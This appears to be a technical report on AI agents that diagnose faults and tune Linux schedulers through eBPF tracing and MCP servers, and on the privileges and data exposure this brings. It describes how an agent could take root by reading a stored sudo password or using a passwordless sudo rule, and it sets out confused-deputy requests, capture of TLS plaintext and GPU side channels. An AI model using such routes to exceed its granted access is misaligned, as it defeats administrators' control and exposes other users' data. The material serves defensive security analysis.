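In tests on live systems, an agent can try to repair a fault as well as diagnose it. AIOpsLab, an early example, divides the work into stages. The top agent on Microsoft's leaderboard for it, built on GPT-4, detected every fault but located only 60% of them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters, including failures in the operating system and hardware. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6% correctly, and both diagnosed and repaired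 the fault in 60.7% of runs. Adding unrelated disturbances lowered the second figure to 53.7%.

Faults below the application were much harder. On 13 problems that earlier benchmarks did not cover, many of them low-level or compound failures, Claude Code's combined score without disturbances fell to 28.2%. In one problem, the researchers injected intermittent errors into the system calls that read from disk. System-level tracing should help most with this sort of fault, but only if the agent thinks to use it. Every agent attributed the errors to the application, and none proposed checking the disk.

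An agent may name the correct cause of a fault without having evidence for it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models, and the best found the correct cause in 78% of cases on one system and 68% on another. GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on the first system and 29.4% on the second. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a similar result from OpenRCA's successor, where a large share of correct answers had no basis in the telemetry. Clark and colleagues found that agents still repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs in which they had diagnosed it wrongly, so an engineer can't take a successful repair as proof of the agent's explanation.

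The OpenRCA, ITBench-AA and SREGym benchmarks give agents metrics, logs and traces of requests passing between services. None compares the same agent with and without kernel tracing, so the evidence for what kernel tracing adds comes mainly from the makers of the tracing tools.

### Agents that tune the kernel

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, went beyond diagnosis and let agents change the Linux scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which thread runs next. Since version 6.12, Linux has accepted schedulers written as eBPF programs. The researchers first gave Claude Code full permissions and asked it to write a basic scheduler. It succeeded in one of three attempts, which took 33 minutes and cost $6. They estimate that an expert would need five minutes.

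SchedCP is an MCP server that gives agents measurements of the running programs, a library of existing schedulers and a service that checks schedulers. In addition to the kernel verifier's checks, the service looks for faults such as a thread that never gets to run, then tests the scheduler in a small virtual machine. A scheduler that passes goes into limited use, and SchedCP withdraws it if performance drops. SchedCP is designed so that the agent doesn't need root.

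Agents using SchedCP made the Linux kernel compile 1.79 times as fast as it did with the default scheduler. On a standard scheduling test, they more than halved the 99th-percentile delay, although their first choice had performed worse than the default. Both gains came from choosing and configuring existing schedulers. When an agent wrote its own scheduler for batch jobs, the average delay fell by 20%, at a cost of $0.45 per workload. The researchers ran each test three times and call the evaluation preliminary. eunomia-bpf, which publishes MCPtrace, also hosts SchedCP's code. A later project, *MorphSched* (2026), uses a similar cycle of generating, loading, observing and rolling back schedulers.

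### Whether agents need raw events

Ingero's developers argue that an agent looking for a root cause should query kernel and CUDA events directly instead of a dashboard's summaries. Their argument has three steps:

1. The cause of a fault lies in individual events and the order in which they happened.
2. Aggregation, which replaces many events with one figure such as an average, removes that detail.
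3. An agent therefore needs data that nobody has aggregated.

The first step suits some faults. A single failed system call can reveal a permission error, as it did in Sarfraz's test. The data-loader case is different because Claude reached its diagnosis without looking at a single event. It worked from counts, averages and percentiles, and its SQL query returned only totals. The useful data was a summary of something that dashboards don't usually measure.

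The second step depends on which figure replaces the events. Suppose a server answers 1,000 requests in 200 milliseconds each and one in 10 seconds. The average rises only to about 210 milliseconds and the 99th percentile doesn't change, but the maximum shows the delay. The argument is stronger for unexpected faults, because someone has to choose the figures before the fault occurs. With the original events, an engineer can calculate a new figure afterwards.

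Wang and colleagues' results are most relevant to the third step. In EviRCA, ordinary code searches the full telemetry for anomalies and condenses them into short records. The model reads these records and can request a few more details, such as sampled log lines, but it can't run code. EviRCA solved 43.9% and 40.6% of cases with two models. OpenRCA's own agent, which writes and runs code over the raw files, solved 13.1% and 13.4% with the same models. It also used 15 to 26 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

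But condensing the data isn't enough by itself. Gopal and Krishnan also calculated anomalies in advance, and without rules for telling faults apart, their method did no better than OpenRCA's agent on one system and slightly worse on part of another. The rules made a larger difference. When the researchers derived them from past incidents and applied them to a separate deployment, the score rose from 14.1% to 35.9%.

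Filtering can also remove evidence of the cause. In one of OpenRCA's three systems, the faulty component was missing from EviRCA's records in 89.6% of the network faults that EviRCA failed to solve, so the model had no way to identify it. But OpenRCA's agent, which had all the raw files, scored below 10% on that system, while EviRCA scored 28% to 30%. These results support keeping raw data so that software can search it again, but they give little reason to give it directly to the model.

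The agent itself does not need live tracing privileges for any of this. For each case, the table compares what the agent used with what a recording could have provided.

| Case | What the agent used | Would a recording have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow data loader | Saved Ingero database | Yes, the agent used one |
| vLLM stall | Saved Ingero database | Yes, the agent used one |
| Outdated metrics port | Live tracing and Kubernetes tools | Probably, even a copy of the configuration |
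| Cache permission error | Live trace of one pod | Yes, if it included failed system calls |
| Slow DNS lookups | Gadget limited to lookups over one second | Yes, this was already a filtered recording |
| OpenRCA and ITBench-AA | Recorded telemetry | Yes, by design |
| Disk errors in SREGym | Live cluster | Probably, if it included failed reads |
| SchedCP | Live measurements and new schedulers | No, each scheduler had to run |

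Someone still needs privileges to make the recording and has to make it while the fault is happening. Clark and colleagues object that a snapshot removes much of the skill of diagnosis, since an agent can't form a theory and test it with a new measurement. That matters most when the first recording covers the wrong part of the system. The agent could then ask an engineer to record something else, but the delay may be hard to accept during an outage, and an intermittent fault might be gone by the time the engineer starts.

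## The privileges that tracing needs and who ends up holding them

Even when an agent works only from a recording, some process needed privileges to make that recording. Linux can grant these privileges in several ways, from full root access to a pair of narrower capabilities, and most servers' installation guides recommend one or two of these methods. The method used largely determines how much damage a mistaken agent, an intruder or a bug in the server can do.

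### From one capability to three

Until 2020, a process needed root or CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broadest Linux capability, to load tracing programs. The manual page *capabilities(7)* lists more than thirty kinds of operation under CAP_SYS_ADMIN, including mounting file systems, changing the machine's name and entering the namespaces that separate containers. The page says the capability can plausibly be called "the new root" and advises kernel developers to avoid tying new features to it. Anyone who took over a monitoring program that held CAP_SYS_ADMIN only to count disk reads gained all these powers.

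Linux 5.8, released in August 2020, introduced two narrower capabilities for this work:

- CAP_BPF permits privileged eBPF operations, such as creating every type of map and loading larger and more complex programs.
- CAP_PERFMON permits performance monitoring, including the system call that opens performance events, and the eBPF operations that tracing depends on.

CAP_SYS_ADMIN still includes both, so that older software keeps working, and the kernel reserves a few eBPF operations for it alone.

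A tracing program normally needs both CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON. A networking program, such as a packet filter, needs CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for configuring networks. *bpf: Implement CAP_BPF* (Starovoitov, 2020), the kernel change that added CAP_BPF, explains that a program loaded with the networking pair cannot read arbitrary kernel memory. CAP_PERFMON lifts that restriction. Kernel memory holds data from every account on the machine, including recently used file contents and encryption keys, so the tracing pair gives nearly as much power as root to read a machine, though much less to change it.

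A tracing program can copy memory from whichever process triggers its probe, even without CAP_SYS_PTRACE. An administrator who checks capabilities by name could miss this, because *capabilities(7)* lists the inspection of other processes' memory under CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

Kernel developers disagreed about how safe a separate tracing privilege could be. Responding to an early version of the proposal, Starovoitov's *bpf, capabilities* (2019), Andy Lutomirski argued that such a privilege should let someone trace "without being able to corrupt the system". He thought CAP_BPF as then proposed could probably be used to crash it. Starovoitov replied that he was still waiting for an example of eBPF and kprobes doing so. In the version that entered the kernel in 2020, writing to a process's memory, one obvious way to corrupt the system, still requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

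eBPF checks these capabilities mainly when a process loads a program. A cover letter for the patches, published by LWN, compares this with opening a file. After the check, the process receives a file descriptor, a number that stands for the loaded program, and whoever has the descriptor "can do everything with it". Some tracing methods involve a further check, since attaching to a kprobe usually means opening a performance event. But an MCP server that gives up its capabilities after starting keeps the programs it has already loaded.

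The same rule allows a safer design, in which a small privileged program loads one fixed tracer and passes the descriptor for the tracer's output to an MCP server that has no capabilities. An attacker who took over the server could then read that output but not load another tracer.

### eBPF programs that act

eBPF programs can call a fixed set of kernel functions known as helpers. Most helpers used in tracing read memory, tell the time or store results, but some change what the traced system does. The table gives the main examples from the manual page *bpf-helpers(7)*, with the privileges each one needs on an ordinary kernel.

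| Helper | What it does | Main restriction | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bpf_probe_write_user` | Writes to the memory of the process that set off the probe | The address must belong to user space | CAP_SYS_ADMIN |
| `bpf_send_signal` | Sends that process a signal, which may end it | It cannot choose another process | CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON |
| `bpf_override_return` | Makes a kernel function return a chosen value | Only some kernels and some functions allow it | CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON |
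| `bpf_skb_store_bytes` | Rewrites part of a network packet | It works only in networking programs | CAP_BPF and CAP_NET_ADMIN |

The privileges for the second and third rows follow from the general rule for tracing programs. Of the tracing helpers in the table, only `bpf_probe_write_user` is among the exceptions Starovoitov lists.

According to the manual, `bpf_probe_write_user` is meant for experiments and can crash running programs or the whole system. When someone attaches a program that uses it, the kernel logs a warning with the process's name and ID. An administrator can use the warning to find the responsible process afterwards, but it doesn't stop the program.

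`bpf_send_signal` requires less privilege, and an agent could easily misuse it by accident. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find and stop whatever keeps opening a certain file. The agent writes an eBPF program that sends a terminating signal to every process that opens it. The program would stop the faulty job, but also the database and the nightly backup if they open the same file. Linux normally requires CAP_KILL to signal another account's processes, but `bpf_send_signal` signals the process that triggered the probe, whoever owns it.

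With `bpf_override_return`, the kernel skips the chosen function and returns a value the program supplied. Developers use this to test how software handles errors, for example by making a memory request fail. Because the helper has security implications, it exists only in kernels built with a particular option and works only on functions that kernel developers have marked for error testing.

The software between an agent and the kernel partly determines how much of this power the agent can use. bpftrace blocks its most dangerous functions by default, but ebpf-mcp's compiled programs do not pass through bpftrace, so the server's privileges and the kernel's own restrictions have to block dangerous operations instead. An administrator who grants CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON for observability also grants the power to end other users' processes.

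### Settings that restrict tracing

Linux has two widely used settings that limit tracing by ordinary accounts. They don't restrain an MCP server that already has the relevant capabilities.

The first setting, `unprivileged_bpf_disabled`, controls who can use the `bpf` system call. According to the Linux kernel's *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/*, a value of 0 lets ordinary accounts use the call, but they can load only a reduced set of programs. A value of 1 restricts the call to processes with CAP_BPF or CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and nobody can reverse this until the machine restarts. A value of 2 imposes the same restriction, but an administrator can lift it. Many kernels start with 2, depending on their build configuration.

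The second setting, `perf_event_paranoid`, covers the performance events system, through which tools sample running code and attach to many probes. Its restrictions accumulate as the number rises:

- At -1, every account can use almost all events.
- At 0, raw tracepoints require CAP_PERFMON.
- At 1, so do events that cover a whole processor instead of one process.
- At 2, the default, so does profiling of the kernel.

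An engineer could lower this setting instead of giving an agent's server any capabilities, but that would be a poor choice on a shared machine because the lower value applies to every account, not just the server's.

Kernel lockdown works differently because it restricts root as well. The feature dates from Linux 5.4, and its manual page, *kernel_lockdown(7)*, lists eBPF and kprobes among the restricted features. According to the page, lockdown switches on automatically when a machine with modern firmware starts in Secure Boot mode, which checks that the kernel carries a valid signature. This could suggest that nobody can trace such a machine.

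Kernel lockdown has two modes, which the manual page does not separate. In the kernel source code, integrity mode blocks eBPF programs from writing to the memory of user programs. Only the stricter confidentiality mode also blocks kprobes, eBPF reads of kernel memory, the kernel's tracing file system and unsafe uses of performance events. Linux distributions that turn on lockdown under Secure Boot generally choose integrity mode, so lockdown usually does not block these tracing features.

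Kernel developer Matthew Garrett explains on his blog, mjg59, that lockdown originally aimed to stop root from modifying the running kernel, which integrity mode still does. He says developers added confidentiality mode for machines whose kernels hold secrets that even root should not see, such as a key for signing files.

For an MCP server that runs as root, integrity mode therefore removes the most dangerous of the helpers that can act on the system and leaves most tracing intact. Confidentiality mode would limit the server much more, but engineers would also lose most kernel tracing, which they need during an outage. The file `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` shows which mode is active.

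### What the verifier cannot guarantee

The verifier does not check a program's purpose, so it does not stop one that reads passwords or ends other people's processes. It also protects the kernel imperfectly, because it is a large, complicated program that has bugs.

Such a bug typically lets a program access memory outside its permitted block, because the verifier relies on the range of values it calculates for each register. If it calculates a range of 0 to 10 for a register that could hold 5,000, it may approve an access far outside the block. A program that can read and write kernel memory this way can change the kernel's record of which account a process belongs to, and so make an ordinary process root.

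The public CVE database, which gives each known vulnerability a number, has several examples. They fall into three classes:

- Errors in calculating ranges. CVE-2020-8835 concerned operations on 32-bit values, and CVE-2021-3490 concerned bitwise operations such as AND and OR. Both allowed reads and writes outside the permitted memory, which an attacker could use to gain root privileges.
- Errors in tracking pointers. In CVE-2022-23222, the verifier allowed arithmetic on certain pointers that might be empty, and local users could gain root privileges.
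- Errors in skipping paths. To save time, the verifier skips a path that looks equivalent to one it has already checked. In CVE-2023-2163, it wrongly treated unsafe paths as safe, which allowed access to arbitrary kernel memory, higher privileges and escape from a container.

Kernel developers have fixed all four bugs, which now threaten only machines without the updates. But another bug of this kind would remove much of the benefit of giving a server only CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON instead of root, because the verifier is one of the main things separating those privileges from root. If the server already runs as root, someone who controls it gains little from a verifier bug, because they already have the access it would give them.

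These bugs also explain why many distributions closed eBPF to ordinary accounts, which keeps untrusted people from submitting programs. An MCP server that accepts compiled programs from an agent gives untrusted people a way to submit them again. bpftrace scripts give an attacker less control, though still some, because bpftrace generates the bytecode.

### Testing the claim that "AI never gets root access"

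MCPtrace's developers present their server as a secure gateway and promise that the AI never gets root access. These claims can reassure an administrator only if the agent cannot obtain the password, the agent cannot reach root by bypassing MCPtrace, and MCPtrace limits what the agent's scripts do as root. The project's own documents contradict the third condition outright, and they contradict the first two under some of the setups they recommend.

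#### The password

The earliest arrangement put the `sudo` password in the source code. eunomia-bpf's setup guide, *Adding bpftrace MCP Server to Claude Code*, gives the password as "123456" and the line where it appears. It worked only on machines where the user's password was "123456", so anyone following the guide had to change the code, set up `sudo` without a password, or use "123456", one of the easiest passwords to guess. The developers called this insecure for production use, and eunomia-bpf's *MCPtrace Documentation Improvement Plan* lists removing the password among the critical fixes to make immediately.

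Later documents describe two conflicting replacements. According to the project's security document, the server prompts for the `sudo` password at startup, keeps it in memory for the session and never writes it to disk. But according to the README, last updated in October 2025, users should save the password in a `.env` file.

That file undermines the promise, because an agent's application usually runs under the engineer's own account and coding agents usually have a tool for reading files. Unless something else blocks access, such an agent can open `.env` and read the password. The password also permits more than tracing. It allows anything that `sudo` lets this engineer do, which on a personal machine is normally everything.

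Keeping the password only in memory is better, but it weakens a different protection. `sudo` requires a password partly to confirm that a person is present and agrees to the command. MCPtrace collects the password once and supplies it for every script in the session, so the engineer's one approval covers scripts that the agent has not yet written.

#### The passwordless rule

The developers also suggest a `sudo` rule that lets an account run bpftrace as root without a password, and their security document recommends it for production. The rule keeps the password out of files and memory, but the README and the setup guide apply it to the engineer's own account. Every program under that account can then start bpftrace as root, including any shell tool the agent has. An agent with a shell tool can therefore run traces without MCPtrace and its limits on time and output.

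According to its manual, bpftrace has an unsafe mode in which scripts can run system commands, so a rule that allows bpftrace with any options amounts to full root access.

The security document also has a safer example, which creates a separate account for the server, with no login shell, and gives the passwordless rule only to that account. An agent running as `dana` could not use the rule directly and would have to go through MCPtrace. eunomia-bpf also recommends restricting the account's access to files and adding AppArmor or SELinux, which confine programs beyond Linux's ordinary account checks. An engineer who follows only the shorter instructions in the README will not get this separation.

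#### The scripts

Even with a separate account, MCPtrace doesn't check the scripts it runs. The improvement plan listed adding validation and fixing the hardcoded password as critical. The developers replaced the password arrangement and later rewrote the server in Rust, but the October 2025 README still has "No script validation" among its security notes. eunomia-bpf lists validation as a future enhancement, along with sandboxing, which would confine a script while it runs.

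Even without unsafe mode, scripts can read memory from any account's programs, including the MCP server itself, which by default keeps the `sudo` password in memory. According to the security document, this memory is never swapped to disk, which helps against someone who steals the disk but not against a tracing script running as root.

The promise is literally true in the safest arrangement, because the model runs elsewhere, nobody sends it the password, and its scripts cannot run shell commands. Even then, the agent chooses what a root process reads. If the password is in a file or the rule is on the engineer's account, an agent with ordinary file and shell tools could obtain root itself.

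### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. MCP servers for tracing are prone to this problem because the Linux kernel checks only the process that asks to load a tracing program and has no information about who sent the request that prompted it.

Suppose a tracing server runs as root for a whole team, and a contractor has permission to use it to study one web application. The contractor's agent requests a trace of the payroll program instead. The kernel would block this request from the contractor's own account but allows it from the server, which runs as root. Only the server can block the request, and to do so it must check who sent it, what that person may see and which processes the trace will touch.

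A login only identifies the caller, and ebpf-mcp's single shared token can't even distinguish one caller from another. A server can identify every caller and still give them all the same access, so an administrator has to ask about authorisation (the rules for what each caller may do) as well as authentication.

#### Reaching Inspektor Gadget's server

Inspektor Gadget's MCP server has no built-in login over HTTP. Following its installation instructions, an engineer installs the server inside the Kubernetes cluster and forwards a port from it to their own computer, where the agent connects to it. There is no login on that port, so any other program on the computer can normally connect too, including one that belongs to a different user.

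Other pods in the cluster can also reach the server, because Kubernetes by default lets every pod connect to every other pod. An intruder who took over a public website in the same cluster could send requests from the website's pod to the tracing server, which would carry them out with its own privileges. The intruder would not need a Kubernetes password or have to mislead a model.

Inspektor Gadget's developers advise operators to put a proxy with a login in front of the server, keep the service off the internet, and write network policies, which are Kubernetes rules about which pods may communicate. The network policies are as important as the proxy, because the proxy doesn't help if the website's pod can bypass it and connect directly to the server.

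#### Granting capabilities to Python

Privileges can also spread when an administrator grants them to the wrong program. Linux can attach capabilities to an executable file, and a process that runs the file gains them. In the README for ebpf-mcp-tracer, which Glama reproduces, the developer recommends this method over running the server as root. The capabilities CAP_BPF, CAP_PERFMON and CAP_SYS_RESOURCE (which overrides limits such as disk quotas) go to the Python interpreter in the project's virtual environment, a folder that keeps one project's Python packages apart from others.

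The developer warns that the grant covers every script the Python interpreter runs and advises using the virtual environment only for this project. That may not contain the grant, because on Linux a virtual environment made in the standard way links to the system's interpreter instead of copying it. The README's instructions follow that link and attach the capabilities to the system's interpreter, so any user's script could load tracing programs.

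The grant may also fail to give bpftrace the capabilities it needs. ebpf-mcp-tracer starts bpftrace as a separate program, and under *capabilities(7)*, a program started this way does not automatically receive capabilities that its parent gained from a file. The parent has to pass them on as ambient capabilities, and the README doesn't mention this step. If the server's code doesn't do this, every Python script on the machine has tracing privileges, but bpftrace does not. An engineer who finds that tracing still fails will probably run the server as root, which is the README's other option.

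Attaching the capabilities to a copy of bpftrace that only the server's account may run would avoid both problems, if the installed version can run without root. But anyone who took over that account could still run the privileged copy.

### Surveys of credentials and flaws

The confused deputy problem becomes more serious if outsiders can easily steal a server's credentials or exploit its code. Researchers have surveyed both risks, though not specifically for tracing servers.

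*Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, a 2025 Trend Micro study by Oliveira and Fiser, examined the source code of 19,402 MCP servers. Of these, 9,294 (48%) recommended passing secrets to the server in a `.env` file. The usual alternative was a plain-text configuration file. MCPtrace's advice is therefore common practice, but most of these servers hold credentials for a database or an online service, while a `sudo` password can give control of the whole machine.

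The survey measured what developers recommend, not how many secrets attackers have stolen. The researchers reported that attackers already search for exposed `.env` files, and predicted that they would look for MCP configurations next. The number of possible targets was growing quickly. One public directory listed 714 servers in January 2025 and 16,098 in July.

Another frequently quoted figure, that 53% of MCP servers use static secrets, comes from a 2025 Astrix Security study of more than 5,200 open-source servers. Static secrets are long-lived API keys or access tokens, which a thief can use until someone cancels them. Oliveira and Fiser instead counted advice about where to keep secrets. The two percentages are similar but measure different weaknesses, and a server can have both.

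As a remedy, Oliveira and Fiser wrote a script that takes secrets from the operating system's protected store and passes them to the MCP server as environment variables when it starts. This improves security by keeping the secrets out of plain-text files, but it does not hide them from a tracer with sufficient privileges on the same machine. The manual page for eBPF helper functions mentions reading a process's environment variables as a use for one of them.

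The most detailed evidence on code flaws concerns the agent's application, not the MCP server. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied programs such as OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. They collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code, in areas including prompt handling, tool execution and permission checks. Every component of such an agent runs with the full privileges of the user who started it, with no internal boundary to contain a fault.

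Many of the faults that Zhang and colleagues describe are ordinary, such as checking permission only after carrying out an action, or loading an add-on before deciding whether to trust it. They argue that the privileges behind such faults make them dangerous. The same reasoning applies to a tracing server, because an unchecked argument that would cause a small error in an unprivileged program can let an attacker run code as root.

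Standard tools for finding security bugs missed most of OpenClaw's. The researchers wrote custom rules using 229 of the advisories and tested them on the other 217. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, found 21.7% of the test cases with its commercial rules and 66.8% with the custom ones. CodeQL, another scanner, rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The custom rules also produced many false alarms on current code, so someone still had to check the results by hand. An administrator who scans an MCP server with standard rules and finds nothing has learned little about whether it is safe to run as root.

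## What traces and GPU readings disclose

A tracing server's traces will contain other people's data even if an administrator gives the server narrow capabilities, its own account and a proper login. This data includes obvious secrets, such as a password in a command, and readings that look harmless, such as a GPU's power draw, but become informative when someone analyses many of them together. An agent may send either kind to the company that runs its model.

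### What a trace of the host contains

Linux separates user accounts by checking each request to open a file or read another program's memory. A tracing program bypasses these checks by copying data from a process that already has access.

Program arguments start with the least protection because any account can normally list the command lines of running programs. Careful developers therefore keep secrets out of them and often use environment variables, which are named text settings that a program receives when it starts. Many containers get their database passwords and API keys this way. Linux lets only the process's own account and privileged processes read these variables.

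This extra protection does not apply to traces. The `execve` system call receives the environment variables together with the arguments, so changing `args.argv` to `args.envp` in Gregg's one-line script makes it print the variables instead of the arguments. An engineer who approves an agent's scripts by eye would have to notice this one-word change to see that the script prints environment variables.

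File names can be sensitive even without the contents. A trace of opened files might include `/home/maria/medical/appeal-letter.pdf`, even if other accounts can't open Maria's folder. DNS lookups show which outside services a program contacts and when. They could reveal that someone on a shared workstation visited a clinic's website, or, on a company's servers, the names of customers who have their own subdomains.

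Ingero's Python feature reads the memory of the traced process to find out which functions are running. Some administrators try to prevent such reading with the Linux setting `kernel.yama.ptrace_scope`. At its strictest value, 3, this setting stops processes from attaching to one another, even with administrator privileges. According to Ingero's README, its newer method, which runs in the kernel as eBPF, still works at that value if the user names the process to trace. The feature collects only names and line numbers, but an eBPF program with the same access could copy the values those functions are using. Administrators therefore can't rely on this setting to stop a tracer from reading a program's memory.

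A collector may also monitor far more programs than the one under investigation. OpenTelemetry's eBPF monitoring program runs as a privileged pod on every machine in a Kubernetes cluster. In TechTarget's demonstration, Grasberger notes that each pod can see every process on its machine, and he limits the monitoring to one namespace. This limit is a setting in the monitoring program, so it reduces what the program collects without reducing its privileges.

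### Why encryption does not hide traffic from a tracer

Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS. The sending program passes readable text to an encryption library, which encrypts it in the program's own memory and gives the result to the kernel to send. The receiving program does the same in reverse. Someone who copies the packets in transit or traces the kernel's network functions gets only encrypted data.

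A uprobe on an encryption library can copy the readable text. In the widely used OpenSSL library, a program calls `SSL_write` with the text it wants to send and `SSL_read` to get the text it has received. A probe at the start of `SSL_write` can copy the text before encryption, and a probe at the end of `SSL_read` can copy it after decryption. The tracer doesn't need the key because it copies the text inside the program, and encryption in transit protects data only between programs. Longer keys, newer versions of TLS and valid certificates therefore don't prevent this.

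The method is limited because the tracer needs a probe for each encryption library in use. Programs written in Go, for example, usually contain Go's own encryption code instead of OpenSSL. A developer can also encrypt a sensitive field, such as a card number, before the program passes it to the TLS library. The probe then copies only the encrypted field, although someone with tracing privileges could place another probe at a point before the field is encrypted.

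How much a tracer discloses also depends on what it keeps. OpenTelemetry's program mainly measures the rate, errors and duration of requests. A trace in Grasberger's demonstration identifies a request by its method and path, `GET /api/quote`. Even a path can be sensitive if it contains a customer's name or a password-reset code. Inspektor Gadget's SSL/TLS gadget captures the contents of connections, which can include login forms, private messages and session cookies. Anyone who holds a session cookie can act as the logged-in user. If the agent's own application uses a library that the gadget supports, the capture could also include the application's conversation with the model provider and its API key.

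### One password, from the command line to the chat log

Suppose `dana` again asks the agent which programs are starting, and the agent calls `watch_new_programs`. While it is watching, a scheduled job under the account `backup` copies a database with this command:

```
mysqldump --user=backup --password=heron-lake-42 shop
```

MySQL's programs overwrite a password in their own command line shortly after they start, so someone who lists the running programs a moment later sees only filler characters. The trace still contains the password, because `sys_enter_execve` fires before `mysqldump` has begun to run. From there, copies of the password spread:

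1. **The event buffer.** The eBPF program copies the arguments into a buffer in kernel memory. Only privileged processes can read this copy, and newer events soon overwrite it.
2. **The tool result.** The MCP server puts bpftrace's output in its reply and may keep a copy for some time. MCPtrace, for instance, stores results for up to an hour.
3. **The model's context.** The agent's application adds the result to the conversation, which is the text the model works from. The application usually sends the whole conversation again at each later step, so the password makes the trip several times if the investigation continues.
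4. **The provider's servers.** TLS protects the conversation on its way to the provider. The provider then decrypts it, because the model needs readable text.
5. **The chat log.** Many agent applications save conversations on disk so that users can resume them. Other programs under `dana`'s account can normally read this file, and backups may copy it to other machines.
6. **A saved trace.** If the collector stores its events in a database, the password is there too, whether or not any agent ever asks about it.

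The model may add another copy by quoting the full command in its answer, which `dana` could paste into a support ticket.

The agent did what it was asked, and the answer required only the program's name. The job's author made the original mistake by putting the password in the command. Before the trace, an intruder using another account had only a brief moment to read the password. Afterwards, the intruder could look in several places, including a file in an engineer's home folder.

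Changing the database password makes every leaked copy useless, provided someone notices the leak. Leaking Maria's file name or a visit to a clinic's website has no similar remedy, because nobody can change those facts.

### What reaches the model provider

Tempo, a program from the monitoring software company Grafana, stores traces of requests passing between services and has a built-in MCP server through which AI agents can read them. Grafana's *Tempo and AI* warns that the server returns tracing data to the agent, "which may forward it to an LLM provider", and asks users to consider their data and their organisation's policies before connecting an agent. It also advises removing traces that contain personal data or security tokens before giving agents access.

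Tempo's MCP server uses the same login and separation between customers as the rest of the product. These controls determine which traces an agent can fetch, but not what happens to the data once the agent has it. Tempo's traces come from software that developers or administrators have deliberately set up to report on requests. Kernel-level tracing can pick up data from programs whose developers never expected anyone to record it, so the same warning applies even more strongly there.

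Ingero's README says of data storage, "Nothing leaves your machine." This is accurate for the recording itself. But the README also recommends connecting the MCP server to Claude Code, which normally uses a model on Anthropic's servers, so the results of the agent's queries do leave the machine. Ingero's blog post is more precise and makes a similar promise only for a model running locally. The database can hold old events for a long time, because by default Ingero deletes events to keep the file under 10 gigabytes but sets no limit on their age.

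The product, the contract and the account's settings determine how long a model provider keeps a conversation, who may read it and whether the provider may train models on it. An administrator has to check the terms for the account the agent uses, since an engineer's personal subscription may have different terms from the company's contract. The terms can govern what the provider may do with the password, but they don't cover the chat log on the engineer's computer.

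### GPU side channels

GPU measurements rarely contain passwords or file names, but they can act as side channels that reveal what someone is doing. A side channel is a by-product of a computation, such as its duration, memory use or power draw, that lets an observer infer something meant to stay private.

Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, described what they believed were the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs. Their spy was an ordinary program with no special privileges that shared an NVIDIA GPU with its victim. It could draw on three sources:

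- **Memory allocation.** Drawing a web page uses GPU memory in a pattern that depends on the size and shape of what is on the page. The spy repeatedly asked NVIDIA's software how much memory was free and recorded each change.
- **Performance counters.** These are counts, kept by the hardware, of events such as memory reads and executed instructions.
- **Timing.** The spy ran its own work on the GPU and measured how much the victim's work slowed it down.

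With such measurements, the researchers identified which websites a person visited, followed the person's activity within a site and inferred the timing of keystrokes in a password box. In a second attack, the spy used performance counters to infer the structure of a neural network running on the same GPU. The recovered details included the number of neurons in a particular layer (UC Riverside, 2018).

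The researchers found that the detailed attacks used against ordinary processors were difficult on GPUs, where thousands of threads run at once and obscure each other's activity. They therefore relied mostly on totals, such as the amount of free memory. Monitoring tools report similar totals, and an agent can request some of them through an MCP server.

### NVIDIA's restriction on counters

The vulnerability database lists the problem as CVE-2018-6260. Aqua Security's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) rates it medium severity and notes that an attacker needs local access to the machine. NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators. According to an NVIDIA help page, the restriction affects Linux drivers from version 418.43 and Windows drivers from 419.17, and ordinary users who try to read the counters may get an error.

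The restriction covers only one of the three sources in *Rendered Insecure*. Programs can still check how much GPU memory is free, and any program can measure time. The paper had suggested limiting how often programs could take such measurements or how precise the results were.

On Linux, root and processes with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can still use NVIDIA's GPU performance counters. Since driver version R565, processes with CAP_PERFMON can too. If an MCP server holds CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON as a narrower alternative to root for kernel tracing, CAP_PERFMON can also give it access to the GPU counters, which an administrator thinking only about the kernel might not expect. Outside containers, this does not apply to processes in Linux's secure execution mode, which includes programs that gain the capability from their executable file.

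NVIDIA introduced finer permissions with driver version R610. An administrator can now allow a user or group to profile work within a single GPU program's context without letting them measure the whole device. The administrator can't limit these permissions to only some of the GPUs a user can already access. NVIDIA plans to remove the older on-off setting in a future release. Until then, turning that setting off gives every user full profiling access, regardless of the finer permissions.

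Administrators have good reason to lift the restriction, because engineers need the counters to make their programs faster. NVIDIA's page contains a script that grants all users full profiling access. Kambli's *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, published by the cloud company Crusoe, explains how to change the driver's configuration. Administrators may therefore have lifted the restriction on any particular server, so someone has to check the setting before giving an agent an account there.

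#### Counters after the restriction

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, found a way around the restriction for customers of cloud companies. They studied NVLink, the fast connection that carries data between NVIDIA GPUs. Some of its counters include traffic from every program that uses the connection, so one user can measure another's. On a single machine, the researchers could tell which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. (F1 is a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100% as a perfect score.)

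The attack also worked on Google Cloud between two virtual machines, which normally keep customers isolated from each other. Each had its own GPU, and the two GPUs were linked by NVLink but weren't using it to communicate. Zhang and colleagues inferred which 3D character the victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. Updating the victim's driver did not prevent the attack, because the attacker only had to install an old, unrestricted driver in their own virtual machine. The researchers tested P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left newer versions of NVLink for future work.

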